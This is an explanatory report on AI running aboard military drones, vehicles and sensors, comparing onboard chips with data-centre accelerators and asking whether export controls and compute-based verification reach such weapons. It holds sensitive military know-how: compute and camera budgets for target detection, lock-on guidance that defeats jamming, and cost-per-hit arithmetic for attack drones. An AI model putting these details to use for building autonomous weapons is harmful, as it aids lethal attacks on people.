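# Military AI on drones, vehicles and sensors, and the limits of data-centre chip controls

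## What is onboard military AI, and what do data-centre chip controls cover?

Onboard military AI is software that runs on a computer inside a weapon, vehicle or sensor and interprets what the device's own instruments record. Typical tasks are finding a vehicle in a camera image, keeping a drone on course for a moving target, working out a position from the terrain below when satellite navigation fails, and telling the sound of a cruise missile from that of a car. The computers are small. Ukrainian firms sell drone modules, each a chip with software and sometimes a camera, that are usually smaller than a bar of soap, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. The paper draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers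 and with drone makers.

Governments and researchers who want to limit AI mostly focus on data-centre accelerators rather than onboard hardware. These are high-power chips, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies link by the thousand to train and run large models. US export rules and most plans for checking compliance with an international AI agreement target them. How much these controls can limit military AI depends partly on how much of it needs such chips.

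### Training and inference

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input such as a photograph. During training, a program gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Inference is using the finished model to get an answer for a new input, without changing the parameters.

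Training takes far more arithmetic than inference. As a rule of thumb, a training step on one image takes about three times as much as an inference on the same image, because the program must also work backwards through the model to find the corrections. If a team trains a vehicle detector on 100,000 images and goes through the set 100 times, the 10 million steps take as much arithmetic as roughly 30 million inferences. On a drone, the detector needs one inference per frame.

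Because of this gap, developers usually train in data centres, then compress small, specialised models until they fit on processors such as Nvidia's Jetson or Google's Coral, as CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* describes. The US military worked this way in 2024. Justin Neroda of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton said in Janes' *AI development training at the tactical edge inches towards reality* that the tools then entering service could run inference near the fighting, but that training there hardly existed. He expected such training to become more common.

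### One camera image, three computers

A reconnaissance drone's camera produces 30 or more frames a second, each with millions of pixels. As the drone flies above a road, one frame might show a truck half under some trees. Any of three different computers could identify the truck and work out where it is.

An onboard chip is a low-power processor that runs models inside the device. It takes each frame straight from the camera, usually shrinks it, and passes it through a detection model, which returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Other software can follow a box from frame to frame and steer towards it. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a module that does this for attack drones, at a cost of $50 to $100. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in the video feed and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and one algorithm then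 tracked it while another flew the drone. Using software to steer a weapon over the last stretch to its target is called terminal guidance. Bigger drones can carry more computing power. The Vector, a reconnaissance aircraft from the firm Quantum Systems, processes high-resolution images in flight on Nvidia Jetson Orin computers.

The drone could instead stream its video by radio to a command post, perhaps dozens of miles away. There a field server, a ruggedised machine in a vehicle, shelter or container, can run a larger model on the frame, compare it with pictures from other drones, and send the truck's coordinates to an artillery unit. Field servers have more room and power than a drone, but they still have to work in difficult conditions. Powerful accelerators give off a lot of heat and need a strong, steady supply of electricity, and systems designed for commercial data centres often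 struggle with shock, vibration, dust and broken connections, according to Washington Technology's *The edge is where military AI meets reality* (2026). Writers commonly use "edge AI" for both field servers and onboard chips, since both sit close to where the data originates. The difference matters for hardware controls because a field server can hold the kind of accelerator that export rules cover, while an onboard module the size of a bar of soap is too small for one.

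The last possibility is to send the footage to a data centre. Ukraine's Delta system, which gives its forces a shared digital map of the battlefield, is an example of central analysis. Delta takes in tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text every day. Its streaming service, VEZHA, uses AI to rank live drone feeds so that analysts watch active combat before empty fields. The VEZHA team might also check the recording of our half-hidden truck later, but it runs automated detection on recorded footage only in the hardest cases, such as low-resolution or high-altitude video, because the analysis uses so much computing. Findings go back to the front as marks on a map that almost every unit commander can open on a phone or tablet. Staff can also label the frame and add it to the training data for the next model.

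A single flight may involve all three. The choice between them depends on whether there is a radio link and how much data it can carry.

### Why militaries put models on the device

Jamming is probably the most pressing reason to run AI on board. A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that a drone uses for control or satellite navigation. CSIS reports that Russian units set up portable jammers covering a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. An ordinary attack drone therefore loses contact with its pilot just as it closes in, but if the pilot locks the onboard software on to the target from outside that radius, the drone can finish the approach alone. Ukraine's long-range drones must cross a belt of jamming about 60 km wide along the border, and some navigate by comparing camera images with satellite and terrain data stored on board. Hills and buildings can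 also cut a radio link, and Ukrainian jammers frequently disrupt Ukrainian drones. *How Might AI Facilitate Uncertainty at the Edge of Warfare*, from the US Air Force's Air University, treats jamming as expected and concludes that portable AI devices must be able to work offline.

Delay is a problem even when the link holds. Ukrainian drone pilots can face a lag of two to three seconds before they can respond to what happens. In that time, a truck driving at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres. CSIS's interviews suggest that the lag alone may make terminal guidance necessary against fast vehicles.

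Bandwidth is limited too. One uncompressed high-definition colour frame takes about 6 megabytes, so video at thirty frames a second takes nearly 190 megabytes a second. Compression can shrink that a hundredfold or more, but many drones share the same crowded frequencies. A drone that analyses its own video can send just a label and a set of coordinates, which fit into fewer than a hundred bytes.

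The fourth reason is radio silence. Anything that transmits can give away its position, and large command posts are especially easy to find. CSIS notes in its work on edge AI that Ukrainian strikes on Russian headquarters at Chornobaivka showed how quickly an army can lose such posts. The Fourth Law hopes to build drones that take off, attack and return without transmitting, though it was still testing several of the necessary parts when it spoke to CSIS.

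The main drawback of onboard inference is its power use. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, older tactical chips are poorly suited to continuous heavy inference, and a device's batteries drain much faster when jamming cuts its link and the work has to be done on the device. This is one reason onboard models are small and CSIS recommends a mixture of central command and local autonomy over moving everything to the device.

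### Export rules and verification

Export rules decide which chips a company may sell abroad, and to whom. The present US controls date from October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* explains that the rules covered the whole country, not only known military buyers. The rules sort chips by measured performance. For example, a January 2026 rule opened case-by-case review for sales to China of chips below set limits on speed and memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200 (Federal Register, 2026). Officials had previously presumed they would refuse such sales. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened controls on chip sales to third-party data centres abroad, restricting sales to centres in arms-embargoed countries and requiring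 licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The new rule is meant to stop foreign users from reaching advanced chips through data centres in other countries, CBS News reports in *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI chips* (2026).

Methods for verifying an international AI agreement are so far mostly proposals. States might agree to test powerful models before releasing them, or to stop training models above some size. Each would then want evidence that the others were complying. The literature calls the state that must show its compliance the Prover, and the party that checks, which may be another state or an international body, the Verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme based on compute accounting,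 in which the Prover shows that permitted activities explain all large-scale use of its AI chips, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for months. The Verifier must confirm that the declared work was what the Prover claimed and that no undeclared work took place in known or hidden data centres. The tools include security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, power meters, staff interviews, whistleblower protection and espionage.

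### Why both concentrate on data-centre accelerators

AI development needs data, algorithms and computing hardware, but only the hardware is a physical object that inspectors can count. Data and algorithms can be stored on a disk, and it is extremely hard to prove that nobody has copied them. Arms control has long relied on physical measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which a 1987 treaty banned. Inspectors told them apart by their neutron emissions, but nobody has a comparable instrument for determining a model's purpose from its parameters.

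Accelerators are also expensive, power-hungry and hard to make. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that creating the largest models takes tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Projects of that size need buildings and electricity supplies that are difficult to hide. One Dutch company, ASML, is the only supplier of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their manufacture. Millions of the chips already exist, too many for inspectors to keep examining, but few companies make them and it is practical to look for the large sites that house them.

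Checking small-scale computing would take much more effort. Baker and colleagues point out that a Verifier might have to look into modest clusters and even consumer hardware, and would need more precise methods, because a small violation can fall within the margins of error of sampling and power measurements. They therefore leave small-scale use outside their scope, while acknowledging that this is a drawback. Harack and colleagues do consider smaller models and weapons, and judge both much harder to govern. They think states could learn to verify rules on data-centre computing within about five years of serious effort, but expect only limited success with AI-enabled weapons over the same period.

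Some analysts doubt that large chips are the right thing to control. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says the core assumption of export policy is that chips are a choke point, and argues that smuggling and more efficient algorithms have undermined it. It adds that small models for specific tasks become more valuable as more people adopt them, an economic point that also applies readily to drones.

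### The argument under test

One could argue from these facts that controls on data centres would miss much of what matters militarily. This argument has four premises, and evidence can help to test each of them.

1. Export controls and data-centre verification cover only large concentrations of powerful chips. To test this, one has to ask whether export controls reach onboard chips and what verification built around data centres would detect. It also matters whether an agreement could verify the AI inside a weapon by some other means.
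2. Important military uses of AI run on hardware below that level. The test is what a chip in a drone or vehicle can compute, and what onboard AI has done in combat.
3. A state can equip that hardware with good models without a large, visible computing effort. Here the question is whether a field model still needs a data centre to build it.
4. Those uses carry much of AI's military value. This turns on whether military advantage comes from onboard chips or from larger computers.

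If all four hold, a state could keep or gain much of the military value of AI without the controls registering it.

The argument depends on all of these premises. If a good targeting model required a very large training run, a Verifier could detect that run in the data centre without inspecting a drone. If most of military AI's value came from using large models for intelligence analysis, planning and influence operations, the part that escaped control might not matter much.

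Informed people disagree about how much chip controls affect military AI. Baker and colleagues, who favour verification, concede that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, disputes the claim that chip controls will not affect China's military plans. It cites procurement documents that show China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, deploying models from the country's leading commercial laboratories and acquiring advanced US chips. The Observatory infers that restrictions which slow those laboratories will slow the military too.

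## What can a chip in a drone or vehicle compute?

A $400 onboard chip can find vehicles in live video using a small part of its rated speed, and it can generate text with an 8-billion-parameter language model faster than most people read. Many jobs on a weapon or sensor therefore need far less computing power than a data-centre accelerator provides. Onboard chips perform poorly on very detailed images, large models, and tasks that require reasoning about a scene in a fraction of a second.

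### Onboard chips compared with an H100

A chip's stated speed is hard to interpret unless the maker also states how many bits are in each number it processes. Most onboard vision models use 8-bit whole numbers (INT8), so the table gives speeds in trillions of INT8 operations per second (TOPS). The amount of memory limits how large a model can fit on the device. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can read that memory.

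| Hardware | Dense INT8 TOPS | Memory | Bandwidth | Top power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (data centre) | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 700 W | roughly $30,000 |
| Jetson Thor T5000 | 517 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 130 W | $4,999 |
| Military card with Quadro RTX 5000 | about 150 | 16 GB | 448 GB/s | about 110 W (chip only) | by quotation |
| Jetson AGX Orin Industrial | 124 | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 75 W | $3,199 |
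| Jetson Orin NX 16GB | 78 | 16 GB | 102 GB/s | 40 W | $999 |
| Jetson Orin Nano 2 (due 2027) | 39 or 78 | 8 GB | 120 GB/s | 40 W | not announced |
| Jetson Orin Nano 8GB | 33 | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 25 W | $399 |
| Rockchip RK3588 (Chinese) | 6 | up to 32 GB | about 34 GB/s | about 10 W | $100–200 for a board |
| AMD Kria K26 (programmable) | 1.4 | 4 GB | 19 GB/s | 15 W | about $250–350 |

The H100 does about 25 times as much arithmetic per second as the Orin NX and reads its memory 33 times as fast. It also draws 17 times the power and costs about 30 times as much, so the two chips' performance is fairly close per watt or per dollar. The Thor, a newer design, does more arithmetic per watt than the H100 and has more memory, though that memory is slower and cheaper.

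The H100 and the Jetson Orin NX differ most in how fast they can exchange data with other chips. An H100 can do so at 900 GB/s, whereas Nvidia's (2026) data sheet for the Orin NX lists gigabit Ethernet, which carries about an eighth of a gigabyte per second. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to pass results to each other constantly, so a warehouse full of Jetsons would spend nearly all its time waiting for the network, even if its combined TOPS were high. The H100 dates from 2022, and Nvidia's current top machines are much faster.

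The table lists bulk prices for Jetson modules after Nvidia raised them without announcement in July 2026. According to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*, the Orin NX 16GB went from $599 to $999 and the Orin Nano 8GB from $299 to $399. Industry observers blamed the cost of memory. Data-centre buyers also face increases, which apply to systems shipped from early 2027, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026).

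$399 is a lot for an attack drone that costs a few hundred dollars and flies once. The Fourth Law's guidance module costs $50 to $100, less than any Orin module even before the price increase, so it almost certainly uses a simpler chip. The RK3588 shows roughly what cheaper hardware can do. Rockchip, a company in Fuzhou, designed it for tablets, video recorders and small computers, and its AI unit is a modest part of the chip.

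The K26 contains an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can rearrange after manufacture. The K26 has the lowest TOPS figure in the table, but an engineer can lay out an FPGA so that data flows from a sensor through each processing step without waiting in memory, which makes the delay short and predictable. Radar and radio equipment has used FPGAs for decades for this reason. AMD also sells larger chips that combine programmable circuits with dedicated AI processors and run much faster.

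Military processing cards are a separate market. Military Embedded Systems' *GPGPU processing cards focused on AI, sensor workloads at the edge* describes a new series of cards from EIZO Rugged Solutions for AI, radar control, signal processing and video analysis. They follow OpenVPX, a standard for boards that slide into a rugged chassis. Several makers have built such cards around the Quadro RTX 5000, the laptop-class graphics chip in the table, which does about twice the arithmetic of an Orin NX and has over four times the memory bandwidth. Much of the price covers protection against shock, vibration and heat.

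### Sparse and dense TOPS

The table lists the Orin NX at 78 TOPS, its speed in "dense" arithmetic, where the chip performs every multiplication. The headline figure of 157 TOPS is for "sparse" arithmetic, where the chip skips half of them. Nvidia's AI chips have been able to do this since 2020, if at least two of every four neighbouring parameters in a model are zero. The chip stores the two remaining values and their positions, and finishes the group in half the time.

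Few models come with zeros in that pattern. A developer has to set half the parameters to zero and then retrain the model to recover the lost accuracy, and many never do. Nvidia used dense models for its early Orin NX benchmarks and described sparsity as a source of extra speed. Dense figures are the fair basis for comparison, and US export rules also use them to calculate total processing performance. Sparse figures therefore need to be halved before chips are compared, but some figures, such as Rockchip's 6 TOPS, are already dense.

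Quoting speed at low precision can inflate the number further. The Thor T5000's headline figure is 2,070 trillion operations per second, but Nvidia's specifications show that this is for sparse arithmetic on 4-bit numbers. The figure falls to 1,035 trillion for dense 4-bit arithmetic and 517 trillion for dense 8-bit arithmetic, a quarter of the headline figure.

Few programs reach even a dense figure. In the Orin NX, 80 of the 157 sparse TOPS come from two separate accelerator blocks, so software that uses only the graphics processor can reach at most about half the advertised speed. The rating also depends on power. The same module was rated at 100 sparse TOPS until December 2024, when Nvidia added a mode that raises the clock speeds and increases the power limit from 25 to 40 W.

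Makers do not always say which kind of figure they are quoting. Nvidia (2026) announced the Orin Nano 2 in August with 78 TOPS and twice the inference performance of its predecessor, but did not specify whether the 78 TOPS was sparse or dense. The older chip is rated at 67 TOPS sparse or 33 dense. A sparse 78 would be an increase of only 16%, which is hard to reconcile with doubled performance, while a dense 78 would be more than double the old rating. Hardware Compass' *Bemutatkozott az NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano 2 modul* (2026) lists the new chip's bandwidth as 120 GB/s and its power rating as 40 W.

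### How much computing a detector needs

YOLOv8s is a popular free object detector with about 11 million parameters. According to its developer, Ultralytics, it needs 28.6 billion operations to process an image of 640 by 640 pixels. Processing 30 images a second therefore takes 0.86 trillion operations a second, so the common estimate of about 1 trillion is sound.

An Orin Nano is rated at 33 trillion dense operations per second, and the detector needs under 3% of that. Real software might reach a fifth of the rated speed, because parts of the chip sit idle while data moves around. The detector would then use about 13% of the achievable speed. On the same assumption, it would use about 70% of an RK3588's achievable speed, which still works. A K26 would probably need a smaller detector or a lower frame rate.

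The estimate depends heavily on image size. Suppose a drone's camera has a 60-degree field of view and records frames 1,920 pixels wide. A truck 6 metres long and a kilometre away covers about 10 pixels. If the software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels across, the truck covers 3, too few to tell it from a bush. To keep the detail, the detector has to work on the full frame, and the work grows with the number of pixels:

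| Image | Operations per image | At 30 images a second |
|---|---|---|
| 640 × 640 | 29 billion | 0.9 trillion |
| 1,920 × 1,080 | 145 billion | 4.3 trillion |
| 3,840 × 2,160 | 580 billion | 17 trillion |

At a fifth of rated speed, an Orin Nano can handle the middle row and an AGX Orin can handle the last. An Orin NX falls just short of the last. Developers can also reduce the computation by searching the whole frame a few times a second and examining only the area around a known target in between. Faster chips therefore mostly let the drone recognise the same truck from further away.

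### How fast a language model can run

For language models, the limit is instead memory bandwidth. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor has to read essentially every parameter from memory. The top speed for a single conversation is therefore the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the model.

With 4 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 4 GB. The Orin Nano must read the whole model from memory to produce each token, and it reads 102 GB/s, so it can produce at most 25 tokens a second. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion in total. At 25 tokens a second, that is 0.4 trillion operations a second, about 1% of what the chip can do. An H100 could reach over 800 tokens a second with the same model, because its memory is 33 times as fast.

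Measured speeds fit this rule well. When Nvidia tested the Orin Nano Super in December 2024, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters ran at about 19 tokens a second, which is three quarters of the ceiling. A 3-billion-parameter version of Llama ran at about 43 tokens a second.

The rule also shows which tasks newer chips will speed up. The Orin Nano 2 has 18% more bandwidth than its predecessor, so the ceiling for the same 4 GB model rises from 25 to 30 tokens a second. The advertised doubling probably applies to work limited by arithmetic, such as processing images. The Thor T3000, which Nvidia announced in July 2026, can do less than half as much arithmetic as the T5000 (865 trillion 4-bit operations per second against 2,070) but has the same 273 GB/s of bandwidth. Nvidia claims the two perform about equally on language and vision-language models (Mujtaba, 2026, *NVIDIA Jetson Thor T3000 &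 T2000 Unveiled For Physical AI*).

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the amount of data they read from memory. One with 30 billion parameters that uses 3 billion at a time still needs 15 GB of memory at 4 bits but reads only 1.5 GB per token, which allows up to 180 tokens a second on a Thor. Such a model suits the Thor's large, slow memory but would not fit on an Orin Nano.

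### Quantisation and pruning

Developers usually train models with 16 or 32 bits per number. Quantisation stores the numbers with fewer bits, so the model takes less memory and runs faster. Suppose the parameters in one layer lie between −1.27 and 1.27. An 8-bit version divides that range into steps of 0.01 and stores each parameter as a whole number of steps, so 0.4137 becomes 41 and the chip treats it as 0.41. With 4 bits there are only 16 possible values. To limit the error, developers split the parameters into small groups and give each group its own step size. Storing these step sizes is one reason a 4-bit model takes up slightly more than 4 bits per parameter.

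Quantizing a network to 8 bits reduces its accuracy very little. Wu, Judd and colleagues (2020), in *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference*, kept every network they tested within 1% of its original accuracy, including networks known to be difficult to quantize. Quantizing to 4 bits reduces accuracy more, but lets a larger model fit in the same memory. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *The case for 4-bit precision*, ran more than 35,000 experiments on language models and found that for a fixed amount of memory, 4 bits per parameter almost always gave the best accuracy. On an 8 GB chip, an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits is usually a better choice than a 4-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. Below 4 bits, accuracy tends to fall quickly.

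Pruning removes parameters that contribute little, by setting them to zero or by cutting out whole sections of the model. Zeros scattered at random save storage but rarely make the model run faster, which is why Nvidia's hardware requires the zeros to follow a fixed pattern. Retraining after pruning usually recovers most of the lost accuracy.

Average accuracy can mislead in military use. Hooker, Courville and colleagues found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) that pruned image classifiers kept nearly the same overall score but did much worse on a small set of unusual or difficult images. A truck half under a tree is a difficult image of this kind, so a compressed detector could pass a general test and still miss more of the camouflaged vehicles that an army most wants to find.

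### Power, heat and weight

Whether a chip is practical depends on the machine that carries it. On a small drone, the computer and the motors share a battery. DJI's Mavic 3, a camera drone widely used in Ukraine, has a 77 watt-hour battery and flies for up to 46 minutes, so it uses about 100 W on average. A computer drawing 25 W would cut the flight to about 37 minutes, and one drawing 7 W to about 43. The computer module also needs a carrier board and cooling, and the added weight makes the motors use more power. Some aircraft can tolerate the extra power use and weight. For example, Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, uses the Orin Nano Super in its fleet. The Orin Nano 2 should help a little, since Nvidia says that in its 15 W mode it matches the older chip's performance with 40% less power.

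Energy is less of a problem for missiles, because many fly for only a few minutes. A 40 W chip running for five minutes gives off 12 kilojoules of heat, enough to warm a cup of water by about 11°C, and the surrounding metal can absorb that. Space, shock and delay are harder problems. A missile travelling at 250 metres a second covers 8 metres between frames at 30 frames a second, so a fast, simple model may be more useful than a slow, accurate one. The electronics must also work after years in storage, so a missile in service may carry a chip several generations old.

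An armoured vehicle's engine and generator can easily supply a few hundred watts. Nvidia's DRIVE AGX Thor, a development computer for civilian cars, draws up to 350 W for the whole system. Removing the heat from a sealed box in a hot, dusty hull is harder. The DRIVE computer is specified for surroundings of 0 to 45°C at most, depending on the version, and a vehicle parked in a desert or in an Arctic winter will go outside that range. An Orin NX slows itself down when its processor reaches 99°C, so on a hot day it may run much slower than its rated speed. Armies pay for hardened versions partly to avoid this. Nvidia's *Jetson AGX Orin Industrial Module* (2023) lists error-correcting memory and a slightly lower clock speed for the AGX Orin Industrial.

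Energy is the main limit for an unattended sensor, such as a buried microphone that detects vehicles. A 10 W chip running continuously uses 7.2 kilowatt-hours a month, which would take over 20 kg of good batteries. A microcontroller drawing a hundredth of a watt could run for the same month on two AA lithium cells. These sensors usually work in stages, with a tiny model that runs constantly and wakes a larger chip only when it detects a relevant sound. If the larger chip draws 10 W and runs for ten seconds, fifty times a day, it uses about 1.4 watt-hours a day. This approach fails if the tiny model does not recognise the sound.

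### What each function demands

Russia's V2U attack drone shows how many functions one small computer can support. Ukrainian military intelligence found that captured V2Us carried a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson, along with a camera, a laser rangefinder, satellite navigation and a mobile phone link. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says the drones can search for targets, navigate using images and fly in groups.

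**Tracking** takes much less computation than detection. Once the target has been located, the software only has to search the nearby area in the next frame for the best match to a small patch of the image. Older methods do this at hundreds of frames a second on an ordinary processor with no AI unit. They fail when the target passes behind something or changes its appearance, and the detector must then find it again. A guidance module can probably be so cheap because the chip mostly has to track the target if a human picks it.

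**Navigation by terrain images** needs storage more than processing speed. Satellite pictures of a strip 100 km long and 10 km wide, at one pixel per square metre, contain a billion pixels and take up about 1 GB in black and white. The drone can match images once a second or less often and rely on motion sensors in between. Snow, darkness, open water and uniform fields cause errors. A faster chip does not help much if the stored pictures are out of date, and Calibre Defence notes that heavy fighting can change the ground enough to make the method unreliable.

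**Radio-signal classification** means working out what kind of transmitter produced a signal, for example a drone's video link or a radar. The models can be small, but the data arrives continuously. A receiver might take 20 million samples a second, or about 20,000 blocks of 1,024 samples. If a small model uses 10 million operations on each block, it needs 0.2 trillion operations a second. Almost any chip in the table could perform that many, but jamming equipment may have to respond within thousandths of a second or less, which favours FPGAs. Covering a wide range of frequencies at once multiplies the work and can justify a large card in a vehicle.

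**Coordination between drones** takes little computing if they exchange only positions and targets. Matching 100 drones to 100 targets with a standard method takes around a million operations, which is negligible for these chips. The radio link is usually the bottleneck, since jamming can cut it. Some V2U drones carry coloured wing markings, reportedly so that they can recognise each other by camera. This is a partial solution to jamming and requires only ordinary object detection. Getting the group to respond well when an enemy does something unexpected is harder, but this depends mostly on better methods and training.

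**Vision-language models** take an image and a question and answer in words. They need far more computing power than the other functions. An operator could ask a drone to find "a fuel truck near the bridge" even if no one had trained a detector for fuel trucks, and the drone could report what it sees in a sentence.

### Language and vision-language models on small chips

Nvidia now markets its cheapest modules for this work. Its announcement of the Orin Nano 2 names open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3. Deepu Talla, who runs Nvidia's robotics business, said that small and medium models had matched the accuracy of the previous year's largest ones. Talla has a commercial interest in that claim. A "medium" model may also be too big for an 8 GB module, which has to hold the operating system and the camera images as well. Even so, small models have clearly improved, so a module bought two years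 ago can run a better model today without any hardware change.

Larger modules can compute more. Maheshwari (2025), in *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*, reported about 150 tokens a second for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a Thor. This exceeds the ceiling of 68 tokens a second for a single conversation because the test ran eight requests at once, so the chip could read each parameter once and use it for all eight. Running requests together might help a vehicle with several cameras, but not a drone that runs one request at a time. In July 2026 Nvidia also announced Cosmos 3 Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model meant to let robots perceive their surroundings and generate actions on a Thor-class computer. The T3000 and the smaller T2000 modules go on sale in the first quarter of 2027, according to TMTPost's *英伟达发布多款物理AI产品，两款机器人计算模组明年上市*.

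Speed is still a serious weakness. A vision-language model turns the image into several hundred tokens and processes them before it answers. For 600 tokens and 8 billion parameters, this takes about 10 trillion operations, or 0.3 seconds on an Orin Nano at full rated speed and perhaps a second or more in practice. A 40-token answer then takes another two seconds at 19 tokens a second. That is as long as the worst radio lag that Ukrainian pilots face, and too slow to follow a moving truck. Such a model can describe a scene or suggest where to look, but a detector and tracker still have to steer. A Thor might give the same answer in under a second, but it uses far more power and the module costs $4,999.

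Small models also contain less knowledge than large ones, and most were trained mainly on ordinary photographs, so thermal images and views from high above are harder for them. They sometimes confidently describe something that is not there. A detector makes mistakes too, but it gives each box a score, and engineers can measure how often boxes with a given score are correct, which is much harder to do for a written description.

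In other cases the image does not contain enough information to identify the target. Calibre Defence considers armoured vehicles and howitzers quite feasible targets for the V2U's software, because they look so distinctive. But both armies move many troops in civilian vehicles, and the drone could hardly identify these as military without seeing uniformed soldiers get in. A larger model would have the same problem if it had only the image. It might do better if it could also use the vehicle's route over the past hour or intercepted radio traffic, but a single drone seldom has that information.

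Onboard chips limit researchers who build general-purpose robots more than they limit makers of guidance modules. Sebastian Scherer's team at Carnegie Mellon University builds robots that search for casualties and assess their injuries in unfamiliar surroundings. "We can only do as much as the compute available allows," Scherer told Nvidia, but he added that models and chips had become fast enough for much more nuanced tasks than a few years earlier. The team uses the AGX Orin and expects the Thor to improve its results.

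## What has onboard AI done in combat?

In the war in Ukraine, onboard AI has mostly steered drones over the last stretch to targets a pilot had already picked. Russia began using it this way in 2023 and Ukraine about a year later. Since 2025 Russia has also flown drones whose software appears to select targets without a pilot, and one of these killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

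The evidence of what onboard AI has done in combat is uneven. Wreckage can show which computer a drone carried and whether it had an antenna. If investigators can read the memory, they can also learn what software was on board, but seldom what it did in flight. Most other information comes from Ukrainian officials, who have reasons to stress the threat, and from manufacturers, who have products to sell.

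### How a drone locks on

The VGI-9 is one of the most widely used targeting systems in Ukraine, according to drone makers who spoke to CSIS. It fits on a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. The pilot must enter a PIN code before a mission, so that anyone who captures the drone cannot use its targeting function. As the drone flies to the target area, the pilot's screen shows how strong the radio signal is compared with the background noise. If jamming starts to drown out the signal, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jammed area.

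When the target comes into view, the pilot confirms it and switches on the lock. The software then flies the drone to the selected point, and can follow a vehicle moving at up to 80 km/h. If the link survives, the pilot can still nudge the drone towards a weak spot, such as thin armour. Without that nudge the aim is fairly coarse, so the drone will probably hit a tank but may disable it rather than destroy it.

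ZIR, a rival system, operates earlier in the attack, looking for targets itself. It can recognise infantry, artillery, tanks, trucks and civilian cars. Its maker says it locks on from 1 km away and hits within about 90 cm. CSIS reports that recognition distances for such systems have grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and 2 km in ideal conditions.

Another Ukrainian manufacturer, who had tested such drones for almost two years, was much less positive in May 2025. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) quotes the manufacturer as calling the technology "raw". The manufacturer said that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, but that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres and the drones had trouble following moving targets.

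Both accounts could be true, because the cameras differ. Many FPV drones still use cheap analogue video, while ZIR comes with its own digital camera. If an analogue image is 700 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, a 6-metre truck at 500 metres takes up about 7 pixels. FPV cameras usually have a wider view than that, so the truck would look even smaller. On the cheapest drones, the camera probably limits recognition more than the chip does.

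### How much lock-on improves the hit rate

The best-known figures come from Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who reports that autonomous navigation raises the strike success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Front-line operators described a similarly low starting point to CSIS, saying that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10–15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots typically manage 30–50%.

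These figures are best read as estimates by people who use or sell the equipment, since the study draws on interviews rather than a controlled trial. They are also not quite consistent. Bondar describes a three- to fourfold improvement, but going from 10% to 70% would be a sevenfold increase, and a highly skilled pilot who reached 70–80% would improve by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. Beginners probably gain the most, and pilots can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

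Success rates also depend on which flights are counted. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained in 2024 that Russian jammers stood along the front line rather than next to the target, so pilots struggled to keep contact with their drones after launch. Lock-on can't help a drone that crashes before its pilot has seen a target. A success rate that counts only the drones that got close enough to lock on would therefore be far higher than one that counts every launch.

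CSIS adds that a unit now often needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This follows roughly from the hit rates, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence. At a 12% hit rate, a unit needs about eight drones on average to hit a target, and at 75% it needs about 1.3.

The modules are worth buying even if the true improvement is far smaller. Suppose a drone costs $400 and succeeds 12% of the time, so each hit costs about $3,300. A guidance module at $100, the top of The Fourth Law's price range, brings the drone to $500. The drone then needs to succeed only 15% of the time to match the old cost per hit. At a 30% success rate, well below Bondar's figure, each hit would cost about half what it did before.

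### Navigation behind enemy lines

The Lyutyi, a long-range one-way attack drone, is reportedly responsible for up to 80% of Ukraine's successful strikes on Russian oil refineries. It can fly parts of its route on its own, but CSIS found that the final approach is mainly manual. Ukrainian officials would not explain how operators stay in contact with the drone during the final approach, when it may be more than 1,250 km away.

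Onboard AI helps these drones reach their targets, but it is one part of a large intelligence operation, and people do much of the work before the flight. Flight paths usually have more than 1,000 waypoints, laid out to avoid Russian air defences. One Lyutyi operator described receiving a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission, with satellite images, radar data and a minute-by-minute schedule.

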